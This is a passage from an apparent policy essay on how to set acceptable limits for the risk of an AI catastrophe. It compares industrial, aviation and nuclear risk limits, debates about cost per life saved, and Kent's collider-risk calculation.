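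An arbitrary figure can thus have authority in its own field and still give no reason to copy it, which is all the third premise requires. But the example of speed limits counts against the strong conclusion, because it shows how an AI limit could be binding without coming from another industry. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to set such a limit. A competent authority would first fix an acceptable probability of failure, which they describe as a normative act, and engineers would then test whether a system stays below it. They note that the EU's AI Act and the other main AI frameworks have not set such a number.

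Their proposal separates the value judgement from the measurement, but it does not specify which number the authority should choose. This hardly matters for small differences in a speed limit, since 29 or 31 would work about as well as 30. But a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe is too different from a 1 in a million chance for the choice to be settled by convention. An authority that chose between them without reasons would be hard to defend, even if it followed proper procedure.

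The sceptic also should not infer that a figure is wrong because it has a bad origin. If a large aircraft really has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, the guess behind the aviation limit did not make that limit wrong. Similarly, if ten regulators set ten different limits for hazards that are morally alike, at most one can be exactly right, but one may be. The disagreement removes our reason to trust any particular figure, but it does not show that all of them are far from the truth.

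### What all the limits exclude

Conflicting limits can still all rule out the same extreme cases. If doctors' estimates of a drug's highest safe dose range from 1 to 10 milligrams, a patient can tell that 100 is too much without knowing which doctor is right. Similarly, an AI regulator may not need to choose between existing limits if a risk is higher than all of them.

HSE's limit for workers, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, is one of the loosest. HSE considers this the most that any substantial group of workers should bear for a large part of their working lives, apart from "fairly exceptional groups". The figure remains part of British policy. HSE (2025) is republishing the framework that contains it and does not intend to change the principles.

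Some researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent or more, though others dispute such estimates. Suppose AI had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's yearly risk of death from AI would then be 1 in 100, which exceeds every limit in the table:

| Existing limit or benchmark | Yearly risk to one person | How far a 1% yearly risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
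| HSE, members of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| HSE, new housing near chemical plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| EPA, benzene in air (cancer cases) | about 1 in 700,000 | 7,000 times |

A sceptic could object that several arbitrary figures are no better than one. The figures' agreement would be stronger evidence if regulators had worked independently, but most regulators appear to have copied other industries. However, this reply to the sceptic holds even if none of the figures is correct, as long as they are not all far too strict. Anyone defending a 1% yearly risk to the general public would have to argue that HSE's upper limit for the public is at least 100 times too low.

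It would be difficult to show that HSE's limits reflect the extravagant caution that Zeckhauser and Viscusi criticised. HSE observes that its limits "rarely bite", because even the most hazardous industries usually do much better. In 1999–2000, the death rate in farming and forestry was about a thirteenth of the limit for workers, and the rate in construction was about a twentieth.

Anyone comparing a percentage risk of AI catastrophe with a yearly limit has to say what period the percentage covers. A 1% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is 1 in 1,000 a year, which equals HSE's limit for workers and is ten times its limit for the public. Spread over a century, the same 1% is 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the limit for the public.

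These limits on individual risk are also much less useful for catastrophes that kill a small share of humanity. If a model adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a biological attack that would kill a million people at random, it adds 100 expected deaths but raises each person's risk by only about 1 in 80 million, well below every figure in the table.

For a large enough risk, however, the reply refutes the strong conclusion. It gives a reason to reject a 1% yearly chance of extinction without first deciding which existing limit is best.

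### The example of risky surgery

Patients regularly accept risks that would be illegal in a factory. Open surgery to repair a bulging aorta, for example, can kill several percent of patients within a month, and few people think surgeons should stop offering it. So society does accept some risks of death above 1 in 1,000.

Starr's disease yardstick leads to a similar problem. Most of the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year, comes from disease. If people judge other dangers by that rate, a risk that high might count as acceptable when they choose it freely. Starr even found that the risk of the Vietnam War to Americans, averaged over all of society, was similar to the average risk from disease.

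Surgery differs from an industrial hazard partly because the patient is usually in danger already. Suppose a patient's artery has a 15% chance of bursting and killing them within a year, and the operation to repair it has a 4% risk of death. If the operation removes most of the danger from the artery, it lowers the patient's total risk of death that year. The 4% risk is acceptable because the patient already faces the 15% risk, and it would be gravely wrong for a surgeon to impose the same 4% risk on a healthy person.

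Consent matters too, but surgeons sometimes operate without it. When someone can't consent to a risk, only the benefit to that person can justify it. For example, doctors may perform a dangerous operation on a patient left unconscious by a car crash because it offers that patient the best chance of survival, but not because it would benefit somebody else.

An AI developer could try to use the same reasoning. If advanced AI were likely to cure many diseases, a person with a terminal illness might sensibly accept a several-percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. But that person can consent only for themselves. A catastrophe would also kill healthy people who expected little from the technology, and people who had refused to accept the risk.

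Fischhoff made this difference explicit by proposing that a new technology is acceptable to society if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. He contrasted this test with cost-benefit analysis based only on totals. A project often passes that kind of analysis if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Surgery on a willing patient who needs it usually passes Fischhoff's test. An AI system with a percent-level chance of killing everyone would pass only if each person stood to gain enough to outweigh their own risk, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

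He accepted that regulators cannot interview everyone on Earth about a global hazard. At best, they can learn what kinds of trade-off most people would accept if they understood them, and he did not think experts could guess this. A developer who relies on the example of surgery would need that kind of evidence, because surgical patients consent to risk only for themselves.

The comparison with existing limits therefore holds only for risks that some people impose on others who have not agreed to them and may gain too little in return. For those risks, all the limits in the table exclude a 1% yearly chance of death. The limits give much less guidance about lower risks, since even HSE's figures for the public leave a 100-fold range between the risks it calls unacceptable and those it calls broadly acceptable.

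## Equal cost per life saved, and the democratic case against it

Many economists think society should spend as much to prevent an expected death from AI as it spends to prevent one from any other hazard, rather than hold AI to the same level of risk as other industries. They argue that when these amounts differ, the same money saves fewer lives.

Suppose one rule costs $100 million per life saved and another costs $1 million. If the government relaxes the first rule enough to free $100 million, one more person dies. If it spends that money on the second rule, it saves 100 people, so 99 more people are alive for the same total spending. It could instead spend $1 million on the second rule, saving one life to offset the one lost, and keep the other $99 million.

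The second programme must be able to grow at that price, and usually the cheapest opportunities run out first. Saving the next life might cost $2 million and a later one $5 million, while the first rule's cost per life falls as regulators drop its most expensive parts. Moving money saves more lives until the last life saved costs the same under both rules. Consistency in this sense depends on the cost of the last life each rule saves, but most published tables report the average cost per life.

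### The estimate of 60,000 lives

In a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA, Tengs compared two real programs. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million for each year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to screening the babies who were being missed would add 192 years of life, while the same money spent on the controls saves about three days.

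The 185 measures in Tengs's study with Graham (she later gave the number as 187) together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would save 1.23 million years of life, a difference equivalent to about 60,000 lives a year. Heinzerling reports their alternative result, that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. The saving can exceed the original budget because some measures, such as advising pregnant smokers to quit, save more money than they cost.

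Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and cited the estimate to Congress as a reason to reform regulation. But over half of the gain came from medicine, and less than 2% came from reallocating money within the EPA. Tengs also repeated the calculation for 139 government regulations alone. Spending the same $4.11 billion on the most cost-effective of them would save 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. That is under a fifth of the total gain, so most of the 60,000 deaths have little to do with badly chosen regulations.

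Both results depend on discounting future years and on the disputed assumption that firms were already paying for controls no agency had ordered. They also depend on somebody being able to move money from a factory's filters to a hospital.

### From comparison to rule

Viscusi (1996) argued in *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts* that spending to save lives must have some upper limit. If the United States devoted its entire national output to preventing fatal accidents, it could spend only $55 million per death, with nothing left for food or medicine. He proposed a cutoff of $5 million per life saved, the middle of the range economists had estimated from workers' wages. Every Department of Transportation rule in his tables met the cutoff, including one requiring emergency floor lighting on aircraft, which cost $700,000 per life saved. The department refused to issue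 rules that cost more than about $3 million per life. The rules that exceeded his cutoff came from the EPA and OSHA, and Viscusi wanted to shift effort from them to transport safety.

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, described an extreme case from his court in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). The dispute was over the last stage of cleaning up a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. Another $9.3 million would have made the soil clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, and no children played there. Breyer thought agencies pursued single hazards too far and chose them haphazardly. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across the government.

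The White House budget office (OMB) had already taken a step in this direction in 1992, when it published a "league table" ranking 50 regulations by cost per life saved.

Viscusi's version of the norm also requires regulators to use the average estimate of a risk instead of the worst case. In his example, one policy addresses a cancer risk known to be 59 in a million. Another addresses a risk that half of scientists put at 60 in a million and the other half at zero, for an average of 30. An agency that looks only at the highest estimate ranks the second risk first and saves fewer people on average. Experts disagree far more widely about AI. Viscusi's approach would require a regulator to average their estimates, instead of acting on the most alarming one alone or ignoring it because other experts think the risk is zero.

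### What a common price would require of AI developers

A common price sets no maximum level of risk. It tells a developer to buy every safeguard that costs less per expected death prevented than the official value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $14.2 million for 2025. Suppose a new model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that would kill a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The developer can add three safeguards, in order of cost-effectiveness:

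| Safeguard | Extra cost | Chance of attack afterwards | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | 5 in 10,000 | 500 | $100,000 |
| Second | $1 billion | 4 in 10,000 | 100 | $10 million |
| Third | $3 billion | 3 in 10,000 | 100 | $30 million |

The developer must add the first two safeguards and may refuse the third, which leaves a risk of 4 in 10,000. If the second had cost $2 billion, the developer could have refused it too, leaving a risk of 5 in 10,000. The tolerated risk therefore depends on the price of safeguards. This attack would kill a million people, yet if 4 in 10,000 were a yearly chance, it would be twice the frequency that HSE considers intolerable for an industrial accident with 50 deaths.

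Withholding the model is also a safety measure, and its cost is the benefit society gives up. With 400 expected deaths remaining, a model worth $20 billion to society would cost $50 million per expected death to withhold, so the rule would permit its release. A model worth $4 billion would cost only $10 million per expected death, so the developer would have to withhold it. Analysts have used more elaborate models to weigh AI's economic benefits against extinction.

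Reducing the chance of human extinction by 1 in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths and justify spending about $114 billion, or about $5 billion if American regulators counted only American lives. Reducing it by a percentage point would justify spending more than $1,100 trillion, roughly ten times what the world produces in a year. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. Applying it to a large chance of extinction ignores the limit on resources that Viscusi used to argue for a common price.

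### Money that nobody moves

The most practical objection is that regulators have no common budget. If OSHA drops a rule, the factory keeps the money it would have spent on compliance, and no official can redirect it to a sickle cell clinic. Heinzerling also asked why Tengs and Graham took money only from programmes that save lives. If the aim is to save as many people as possible, she wrote, they could have started with tobacco subsidies or the billions that Americans spend on leaf blowers and soft drinks.

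Economists reply that money saved on a rule can protect health even if no official redirects it. Regulation raises prices and lowers wages, and people with less money spend less on their health. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimated that a rule causes more deaths than it prevents if it costs more than about $99 million per life saved, with a range of $75 million to $123 million.

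Broughel and Viscusi estimate how much regulatory cost leads to one death by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. Suppose that value is $10 million and people cut their health spending by 10 cents for every dollar they lose. A rule that costs them $100 million then removes $10 million of health spending, which would have prevented one death. But the link between income and survival is uncertain. Broughel and Viscusi cite one study in which Swedish lottery winners became less likely to die, and another in which winning had no effect on adult deaths.

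Officials have tried to use this reasoning. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of an OSHA rule on air contaminants because its cost might cause more deaths than the rule would prevent. Congress summoned two of the office's analysts to testify, and the government's auditors objected that a correlation between income and death rates did not prove that one caused the other.

Even if the $99 million figure is right, only the most expensive rules cause more deaths than they prevent. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved would still prevent about two deaths for every one it caused. Repealing it would leave people with more money for other things they value, which may be a good reason to repeal it, but more people would die. The claim that unequal costs per life saved waste lives holds only if the money saved goes to a cheaper way of saving lives.

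An AI company that skips a safeguard will probably spend the money on computing power instead of vaccines. But it can move money within its own safety budget. If it spends $50 million to prevent each expected death from one danger and neglects another where it could do so for $1 million, the simple argument for reallocation applies in full.

### Deaths that differ

Requiring the same cost per life saved everywhere treats every death alike. In *Pricing the Priceless*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) compared three activities with a risk of death slightly below one in a million: a day of skiing, a day of construction work, and drinking about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old legal limit. They would regulate the water first because nobody agreed to the arsenic. Construction would come next, since many workers take the job under economic pressure and know little about its hazards, and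 skiing would come last.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, accepted much of this in *Your Money or Your Life*, his New Republic review of their book *Priceless*. He agreed that some kinds of death cause more concern than others and that it matters whether the poor bear most of the risk. In *Valuing Life*, published the same year, Sunstein (2004) called using one figure for all risks "a serious mistake". In his view, the economic theory itself supports a higher value for preventing cancer, because people would pay more to avoid it.

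This changes the norm to an equal price for similar deaths. That norm could excuse any rule if its defenders invented a new distinction whenever two prices differed. To prevent that, a regulator that pays double to prevent involuntary deaths from polluted water should also pay double to prevent involuntary deaths from polluted air. The regulator should also justify the size of the premium. People's special dread of cancer might justify a fourfold gap between cancer and safety rules, which is roughly the gap Morrall's figures showed without discounting, but a 75-fold gap is much harder to justify that way.

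Fairness also concerns who pays. Sunstein imagined a strict arsenic standard that cost $900 million a year and prevented at most five deaths, or at least $180 million per life saved. Many households would pay $600 more a year for water, whether or not they thought the protection worth it. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) describes a similar dispute about giving rich and poor lives the same value. Supporters say this treats people as equals, and opponents say it makes poor people pay more for safety than they want to.

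For AI, these considerations mostly favour spending more than the standard price. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people especially dislike risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable, involuntary, irreversible, man-made or catastrophic, and a large AI disaster could be all six. Many of the people at risk are also poor and would bear little or none of the cost of the safeguards. Sunstein argues that when people receive protection without paying its full cost, the right value for the lives of the poor may be higher than one based on their own willingness to pay.

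### Rights against being harmed

Ackerman and Heinzerling object to pricing lives at all. It is wrong to kill someone for $6.3 million, the official value of a life when they wrote, and they see no reason why selling small chances of the same death should be allowed. If a life has infinite value, they argue, a millionth of it does too. They also ask whether a company may endanger the public without blame as long as it has spent the official sum on safety.

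Sunstein replied in The New Republic that every safety rule implies a price, whether or not officials state it. Carbon monoxide from cars kills people, yet no one proposes to eliminate it, because that would mean giving up the petrol engine. Treating life as infinitely valuable would forbid any avoidable risk of death, however small, and so nearly all driving and building. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its 1980 ruling on OSHA's benzene standard, which held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Sunstein later discussed the view that a right to be free of certain small risks depends on how rich a society is.

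Refusing to state a price can also weaken protection. In 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from soot and ozone. Both the campaign group Public Citizen and Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the official method, objected. Public Citizen urged the agency to "strengthen how it values human life and health", and Viscusi, according to Newsday, called the resulting value of zero "unprecedented".

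These replies show that people may sometimes weigh money against risk, but not that a risk is permissible whenever a cost-benefit calculation favours it. A neighbour who drives past my house imposes a tiny risk on me, and I impose a similar one in return. But a company that exposed everyone to a 1% chance of death could not defend itself by pointing out that the next safeguard was expensive. A right against being harmed can forbid large risks that people have not accepted and leave smaller ones to a comparison of costs, although it does not determine exactly where the line lies.

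### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in a nearby wilderness. As citizens they opposed it, but most would have gone skiing there if somebody had built it. Heinzerling and Ackerman see no contradiction, because a person buying a lift ticket has no way to vote for wilderness. Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument about wages in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). A worker may take a dangerous job out of duty to a family that needs the income, so the pay does not measure what the worker thinks a life is worth.

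The official values rest largely on the extra wages people earn for riskier work. In the studies behind the EPA's figure of $6.1 million per life, American workers earned about $61 more a year for each extra 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. The economist Amartya Sen argued that it makes little sense to ask how much one person would pay to clean up an oil spill, since the answer should depend on whether everyone else pays too. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that adding up existing preferences leaves people no chance to change their minds through discussion.

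Economists answer that citizens can be careless when they do not know what their choices cost. A student can oppose a ski resort without paying anything, and voters may demand pure water until they learn that it costs $600 a year. Sunstein argues that stating a price makes the trade-off public, so people can object to it. A common price could therefore inform a democratic decision without determining it. Sunstein accepts that a rule may improve welfare even if it fails the cost test, but he would let regulators depart from the test only "in compelling cases".

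Wages are an especially poor guide to the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. A roofer who accepts $61 for an extra risk expects their children to live on even in the worst case. Extinction would also kill the children and everyone else the roofer knows. Sunstein concedes that he might pay $60 to remove a risk to himself and much more to remove it from his child, and that the standard figures leave this out. No one can buy protection from extinction for themselves alone, so Sen's objection applies fully.

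### Protections that legislatures choose

A legislature may want stronger protection against one hazard than another. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that Congress told the EPA to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health. The firm suggests that Congress understood how much "our society recoils from putting a price on health and life". In 1981 the Supreme Court read OSHA's law in a similar way. The law requires protection as far as is "feasible", which the court took to mean "capable of being done", whether or not the protection is worth the money.

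Viscusi saw such laws as the problem. He wanted a "super-mandate" that would impose a common cost-benefit test regardless of what the older statutes said. The House of Representatives passed a bill of this kind in 1995, but by the summer of 1996 the House and Senate had not agreed on one, and the president had threatened a veto.

The best reply is that legislators pass safety laws one at a time and rarely learn what those laws imply about the cost of saving a life. Viscusi and a colleague found that the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites spent a median of $3.6 billion per cancer case prevented, which few voters can have knowingly chosen. But this is a reason to show Congress the figures and ask it to decide again. Breyer's group of insulated officials would make the choice for Congress, so the democratic objection applies more strongly to his proposal than to a published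 league table.

Legislators may also have good reason to let an agency act before anyone can calculate the benefits. In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) argue that the EPA ordered most of the reduction of lead in petrol in the 1970s, under a law that let it restrict fuel additives that endangered health. Lead levels in people's blood then fell, and this drop supplied the data for the EPA's calculations in the 1980s, which strongly supported removing lead. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite this case, but a regulator that had waited for the calculations might have waited indefinitely. An AI regulator could have the same problem, because nobody can yet measure how many deaths most safeguards prevent.

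### Whether unequal prices are a fault

Unequal costs per life saved are clearly a fault when one decision-maker controls the spending on both risks and has no reason to treat the deaths differently, because it could save more people with the same staff and money. A gap between agencies with different statutes may reflect consent, fairness or a decision by Congress, so it is not a fault in itself. It still needs an explanation, and a larger gap needs a better one.

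Applying the same price per life saved everywhere does not show that the price is right. A government that refused to spend more than $1,000 to prevent any death would be consistent. According to ACUS, an EPA official told Congress in 1985 that the agency's figure of $1 million per life was "in essence an arbitrary figure". Regulators could make their rules consistent by adopting such a figure everywhere, but the figure would be no better justified.

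Someone who defends spending different amounts per life saved can still call a strict AI limit wasteful if another rule would give the same protection for less money, or harmful if its costs caused more deaths than it prevented. They can also argue that the legislature misunderstood the evidence. But they cannot object to the limit merely because it differs from the one for nuclear power, or call it irrational just because it costs more per life saved than a road safety rule.

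A lax limit is harder to defend on democratic grounds. No legislature has chosen a limit that an AI company sets for itself, and even Congress would represent only about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill. Consent, fairness and the dread of large disasters also count in favour of more protection than usual. So an economist and a democratic critic should agree that a developer must at least buy the safeguards that cost less per expected death prevented than society normally pays. They disagree about how much more the developer should do, and the normal price per life saved cannot settle that.

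## Holding AI to the strictest existing regime

A rule that requires the same cost per life saved everywhere can leave a large risk in place if the next safeguard is expensive. Under a stricter approach, called levelling up, the government raises the weaker protection in existing rules to match the stronger. For AI, that means meeting the strictest standard in force in any hazardous industry.

Part of the case for levelling up is fairness. Suppose people living near a factory are much safer than people living near a mine, and nobody can give a good reason for the difference. Relaxing the factory's standard would make the rules consistent, but it would make the factory's neighbours less safe without protecting the mine's neighbours. Tightening the mine's standard would give the mine's neighbours the protection they are asking for.

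The case also rests on severity, since a hazard that could kill everyone should not be held to a laxer standard than one that could kill a few people. This holds even if no existing limit is exactly right. If a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people is too high, so is the same chance of an event that kills 8 billion.

Journalists and researchers often make this comparison. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that hardly anyone would accept the reported risk from AI if it came from an aircraft, a medicine or a nuclear power station. Its hypothetical example was Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

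In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasoned that if a nuclear meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, extinction is acceptable only at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Those multiples imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The interview also quotes AI executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, without giving a time period. A 10% chance spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Spread over ten years, it is about 1 in 100 a year, which is 1 million to 10 million times Russell's limits.

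Russell made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, but the difference in deaths is far larger. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many. NDTV reported that Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". A single limit borrowed from an existing regime would not be enough for that.

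In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer would borrow methods from other industries rather than a numerical risk limit. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous, but spoke only for themselves. They reviewed five AI companies' safety policies and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the threshold at which it would halt. Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies fall short of industries whose worst accidents could never approach extinction. For example, society could survive more than fifty years of mass-produced cars without modern seat belts because no car crash can end civilisation.

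The comparison supports requiring companies to estimate the total risk and publish a threshold, but it does not determine what the threshold should be, since a company could copy NASA's procedure and still choose a very lax one.

### Kent's calculation

The most detailed attempt to scale an existing limit up to extinction comes from a dispute in particle physics. In 1999 physicists considered whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. There are strong theoretical reasons to think this can't happen, and two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter.

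The groups used such facts to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten-year life. One group, led by Dar, obtained a main bound of 1 in 50 million. The other, led by Busza, obtained several bounds, and first described one of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It later removed the phrase and tightened that bound to 1 in 100,000.

The laboratory started the collider in 2000. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, law professor Johnson (2016) compared this decision with those of the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration, which often act on a 1 in a million chance of killing a single person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to more than 700,000 expected deaths.

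In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He multiplied Dar's bound of 1 in 50 million by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. Kent was confident that no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

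Kent justified it with two standard principles of risk analysis. People are usually risk averse, so a gamble is at least as bad as suffering its average loss for certain. And killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. So a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

To find an acceptable level, he started from British guidance on the disposal of solid radioactive waste:

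1. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed people. Operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in 1,000,000. The board also set a separate limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for unlikely natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries.
2. The most exposed group usually contains between a few people and a few hundred, and Kent thought a typical event would kill fewer than ten. He therefore read the guidance as rejecting any yearly risk above 1 in 1,000,000 of killing about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year.
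3. Extinction would kill 6 billion people. Dividing 0.000005 by 6 billion gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵, or 1 in a million billion.
4. Because people are risk averse, and might consider 6 billion deaths more than 6 billion times as bad as one, the acceptable yearly risk should be far below 10⁻¹⁵.
5. If about 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction today would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive in his round figures. Counting those lives, the limit falls to far below 10⁻²² a year.

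Kent called the last step controversial because it depends on the moral standing of people who would never exist. Even a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is 3 billion times lower than the risk that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly considered just about acceptable for the first atomic bomb test.

Some of Kent's choices made the limit stricter. If he had used the board's upper figure of 1 in 100,000, the limit would have been ten times looser. If the exposed group had numbered 300 instead of five, and an accident killed them all, it would have been another 60 times looser. Together, these changes give a limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, still far below any regulators have set for a single industry.

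### Benefits, practicality and natural risks

Kent answered several objections to his calculation, including that it counts the risk of an experiment but ignores its benefits. He replied that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for benefits, because people would refuse to run a collider on those terms despite its scientific value. He accepted that 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict, since basic research might lead to discoveries that save many lives. But that argument would justify the risk by its benefits, whereas the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

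This reply works better for a collider than for a technology with large practical benefits. Governments permit cars even though cars are certain to kill more than a million people worldwide each year. In expected deaths, a million deaths a year equals a 1 in 8,000 yearly chance of killing everyone alive today. Few people would accept that chance of extinction in exchange for cars. This may be because drivers and passengers choose to travel, or because extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. Either way, the number of certain deaths people would accept does not give a single limit for every technology.

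Another objection is that limits as low as 10⁻¹⁵ are "impossibly Utopian" and would halt progress. Kent pointed out that regulators already use limits of 1 in a million quite widely, and he thought careful work could make a specific catastrophe far less likely than that. For example, physicists could have done more theoretical research and tested the new physics with cautious preliminary experiments before running the collider at full power. He accepted that such low limits might delay or prevent some experiments, and said governments should reconsider them if they proved impossible to apply consistently. It is also unclear whether anyone could show that a risk was this small.

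People also care about more than survival, and many take up dangerous hobbies. Perhaps humanity should likewise accept some danger for a better life. Kent called this arguable, but replied that regulators count lives because the value of life seems more widely shared and more strongly held than most other values. A limit based on something else would need similar agreement, which he did not think existed.

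The last objection appeals to natural risks. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. This threshold matches the stricter of Russell's two figures.

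Kent saw no reason to accept an easily avoidable danger because another danger exists. Everyone alive today will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing to deaths from natural causes. People may also become able to deflect asteroids. Kent's argument counts equally against HSE's defence of 1 in a million, which compares that figure with the background risk of death. But he acknowledged that many thoughtful people find some version of the asteroid test reasonable.

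### Individual risk and expected deaths

Kent noted that Dar's bound of 1 in 50 million is similar to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. But if everyone faces the risk together, the same bound means 120 expected deaths. Any attempt to apply an existing limit to extinction has to deal with this difference between individual risk and total expected deaths.

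In an extinction, each person's risk of death equals the probability of the event. A limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore remains 1 in 10,000 when a regulator applies it to extinction. If the regulator instead tries to keep expected deaths the same, the limit depends on how many people the original activity endangered:

p = L × n ÷ N

Here p is the highest acceptable yearly chance of extinction, L is the existing limit on individual risk, n is the number of people exposed at that limit, and N is the world's population. With L at 1 in 10,000 and N at 8 billion, the results are:

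| People exposed in the original activity | Expected deaths allowed each year | Equivalent yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 in 80 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 80 billion |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 80 million |
| 8 billion | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people may be exposed, so it gives no reason to choose one row over another. Kent's calculation has this weakness because the board's figures applied to individual risk. A site with 300 people at the limit could comply, as could a site with five.

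Applied to extinction as an individual risk, the aviation standard is about nine times looser than HSE's limit for the public. The standard allows a chance of about 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each type of catastrophic failure, or 1 in 10 million in total for an aircraft with 100 such types. An AI catastrophe could happen at any time, so the equivalent traveller is someone who never leaves the aircraft. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that person's risk is about 1 in 1,100.

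Comparing expected deaths gives a much stricter limit. An aircraft that flew all year with 200 people aboard would cause about 0.18 expected deaths if every accident killed them all. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 46 billion would cause the same number of expected deaths. If 10,000 such aircraft were in the air at any moment, they would cause about 1,750 expected deaths a year, equivalent to an extinction risk of 1 in 4.6 million. Depending on the method of comparison, the same safety standard leads to limits that differ by as much as a factor of about 40 million. Anyone who proposes "one in a billion" for AI needs to say whether it applies to an hour, a year or a model, and whether it covers one company or all of them.

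Neither method is satisfactory by itself. Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people could die, so it can be the same for a hazard that could kill one person and one that could kill everyone. Expected deaths do account for the number, but someone must decide whether to compare AI with one aircraft or a whole industry.

Limits on societal risk already cover accidents with many deaths, so they can be applied to extinction without conversion. For nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in 10 million as broadly acceptable. Extinction falls within this category. If AI is held to a standard at least as strict as a nuclear site's, its yearly chance of causing extinction should be no higher than 1 in 100,000, and a regulator would press for further reductions until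 the chance fell below 1 in 10 million.

The argument from severity supports these figures without scaling them. Justifying a lower limit, such as Russell's or Kent's, also requires showing how much stricter a limit should become as the death toll rises. The nuclear figures still need one adjustment, because they apply to a single site. Ten AI developers that each just met the 1 in 100,000 limit would together impose a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

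### Problems with copying the strictest rule

When regulators set different limits for hazards that are morally alike, the strictest limit probably comes from a regulator that was too cautious. Always adopting the strictest limit therefore tends to repeat that regulator's mistake.

American radiation protection may be an example of excessive caution. Operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to Britain's ALARP. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas 2026), the health physicist Emily Caffrey says that in practice "people just drove doses as low as possible". Such caution can do harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker in full protective equipment, who may suffer more from heat stress than from the small dose of radiation the equipment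 prevents.

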